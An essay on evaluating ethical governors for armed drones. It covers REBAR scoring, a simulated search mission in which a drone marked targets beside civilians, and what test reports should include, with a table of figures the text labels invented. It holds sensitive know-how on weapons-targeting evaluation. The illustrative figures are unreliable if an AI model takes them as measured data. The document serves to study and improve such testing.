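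REBAR also reports a confidence value, which is the share of measurements the drone passed, not a classifier's confidence in a label. If a behaviour involves two measurements, with difficulties of 30 and 80, a drone that passes both gets a score of 30, the lower of the two, with a confidence of 100%. A drone that passes only the harder one gets a score of 80, because the program ignores the failure when it takes the minimum, but its confidence drops to 50%. Diller and colleagues report both numbers because the score alone would rank the worse drone higher.

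### A drone that recognised bystanders and marked targets beside them

For their demonstration, Diller and colleagues generated 215 configurations of a search mission, varying the drone's direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, and the density and closeness of civilians. The configurations covered 12 levels of difficulty, with about 18 at each level. If each configuration ran once, even a perfect result at one level would be consistent with an error rate of up to 15%. A test of this size can expose a large failure but can't establish that a drone is safe.

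The drone classified civilians and enemies well, found most of what it was looking for and usually completed its mission. But even at low difficulty, it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back. Diller and colleagues conclude that it should not operate where civilians are likely to be present.

This result counts against treating perception as the weakest part of every system. A better camera would do little for a drone that already recognises the bystander and still marks the target. The drone may have had no rule about bystanders. Before engaging a target, it needed a confident detection, observations from several viewpoints and a label that stayed the same from frame to frame. These conditions all concern the target's identity, and none concerns people standing beside it.

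If so, a rule-based governor is a good remedy. A ban on marking any target that has a civilian within a set distance could be written in one line, and the drone apparently had most of the labels it needs. Critics who dismiss governors because perception is unreliable overlook cases like this, where the labels are fairly good but the machine has no instructions for using them.

A perception error could still be part of the cause. Recognising a civilian at some point in a flight is easier than determining, at the moment of marking, that he is 20 metres from the target. The drone might have classified him correctly but misjudged the distance, or lost sight of him behind a wall. Under the pass mark used in the vehicle example, a drone could also miss a bystander in almost half of the frames and still count as good at recognising bystanders.

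REBAR can swap in perfect labels, which could settle this. Degraded labels, for example with one bystander in ten hidden, could show how much error the rules can tolerate. Diller and colleagues report no results from either test, so the missing rule remains the likelier explanation but is unproven.

The demonstration also used one drone with a simple search program and did not vary the weather. It took place entirely in simulation, which Diller and colleagues acknowledge can't measure how well a machine withstands physical tampering or whether its hardware kill switch works. The finding about bystanders is therefore good evidence about this drone and a useful warning about others, but it isn't enough to estimate how often armed drones in general have the same fault.

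### What a test report should contain

Someone who has to judge a governor needs three error counts for each condition. The classifier's errors come from comparing its labels with the true ones. The rule check's errors come from giving it the true labels and counting the harmful actions it still permits. The errors of the whole system come from running everything together. The invented figures below are for 10,000 simulated missions in each condition:

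| Condition | Missions with a dangerous wrong label | Wrongful attacks with true labels | Wrongful attacks by the whole system | Lawful targets attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, clear | 10 | 0 | 2 | 92% |
| Town, clear | 300 | 0 | 210 | 88% |
| Town, clear, civilians beside the target | 40 | 900 | 910 | 90% |
| Town, fog, civilians beside the target | 700 | 900 | 150 | 12% |

In the second row, the rules work but the classifier needs improvement. In the third, the classifier performs fairly well and the problem is in the rules, as may have been the case with the REBAR drone.

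The whole-system figure in the last row is misleading on its own. The weapon makes fewer wrongful attacks in fog than in clear weather because it seldom finds a target. A camera that worked in fog would reduce its label errors but could raise its wrongful attacks towards 900. The report should therefore also give the share of lawful targets attacked, since a weapon that never fires makes no wrongful attacks.

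The rule check takes the least work of the three to examine, because a model checker can cover every combination of assertions without running 30,000 trials. But the check has to count harm to protected people as well as departures from the written rules, because a drone with no rule about bystanders can mark a target beside one without breaking any rule.

Testers should report each error rate with the number of independent trials behind it and the highest true rate that those trials fail to rule out. A system that makes no errors in 40 trials could still have a true error rate of about 7%. Testers should also name the software version, describe the attempts to deceive the software, and list separately the cases in which lawyers disagreed about the correct label.

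It would also help to give soldiers the same footage and record their mistakes. The guidebook recommends human performance as a baseline, and Arkin and Sharkey argued for years about how soldiers and machines compare when nobody had measured it. Soldiers might make fewer mistakes than the classifier in the town and more in the desert, in which case a commander could use each where it does better.

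The report should also list the untested conditions. A governor can use that list directly if it can recognise the conditions from a clock, a map or a weather report. If the testers never tried the classifier in snow and the forecast is for snow, the governor can treat every label as "unknown" and hold fire.
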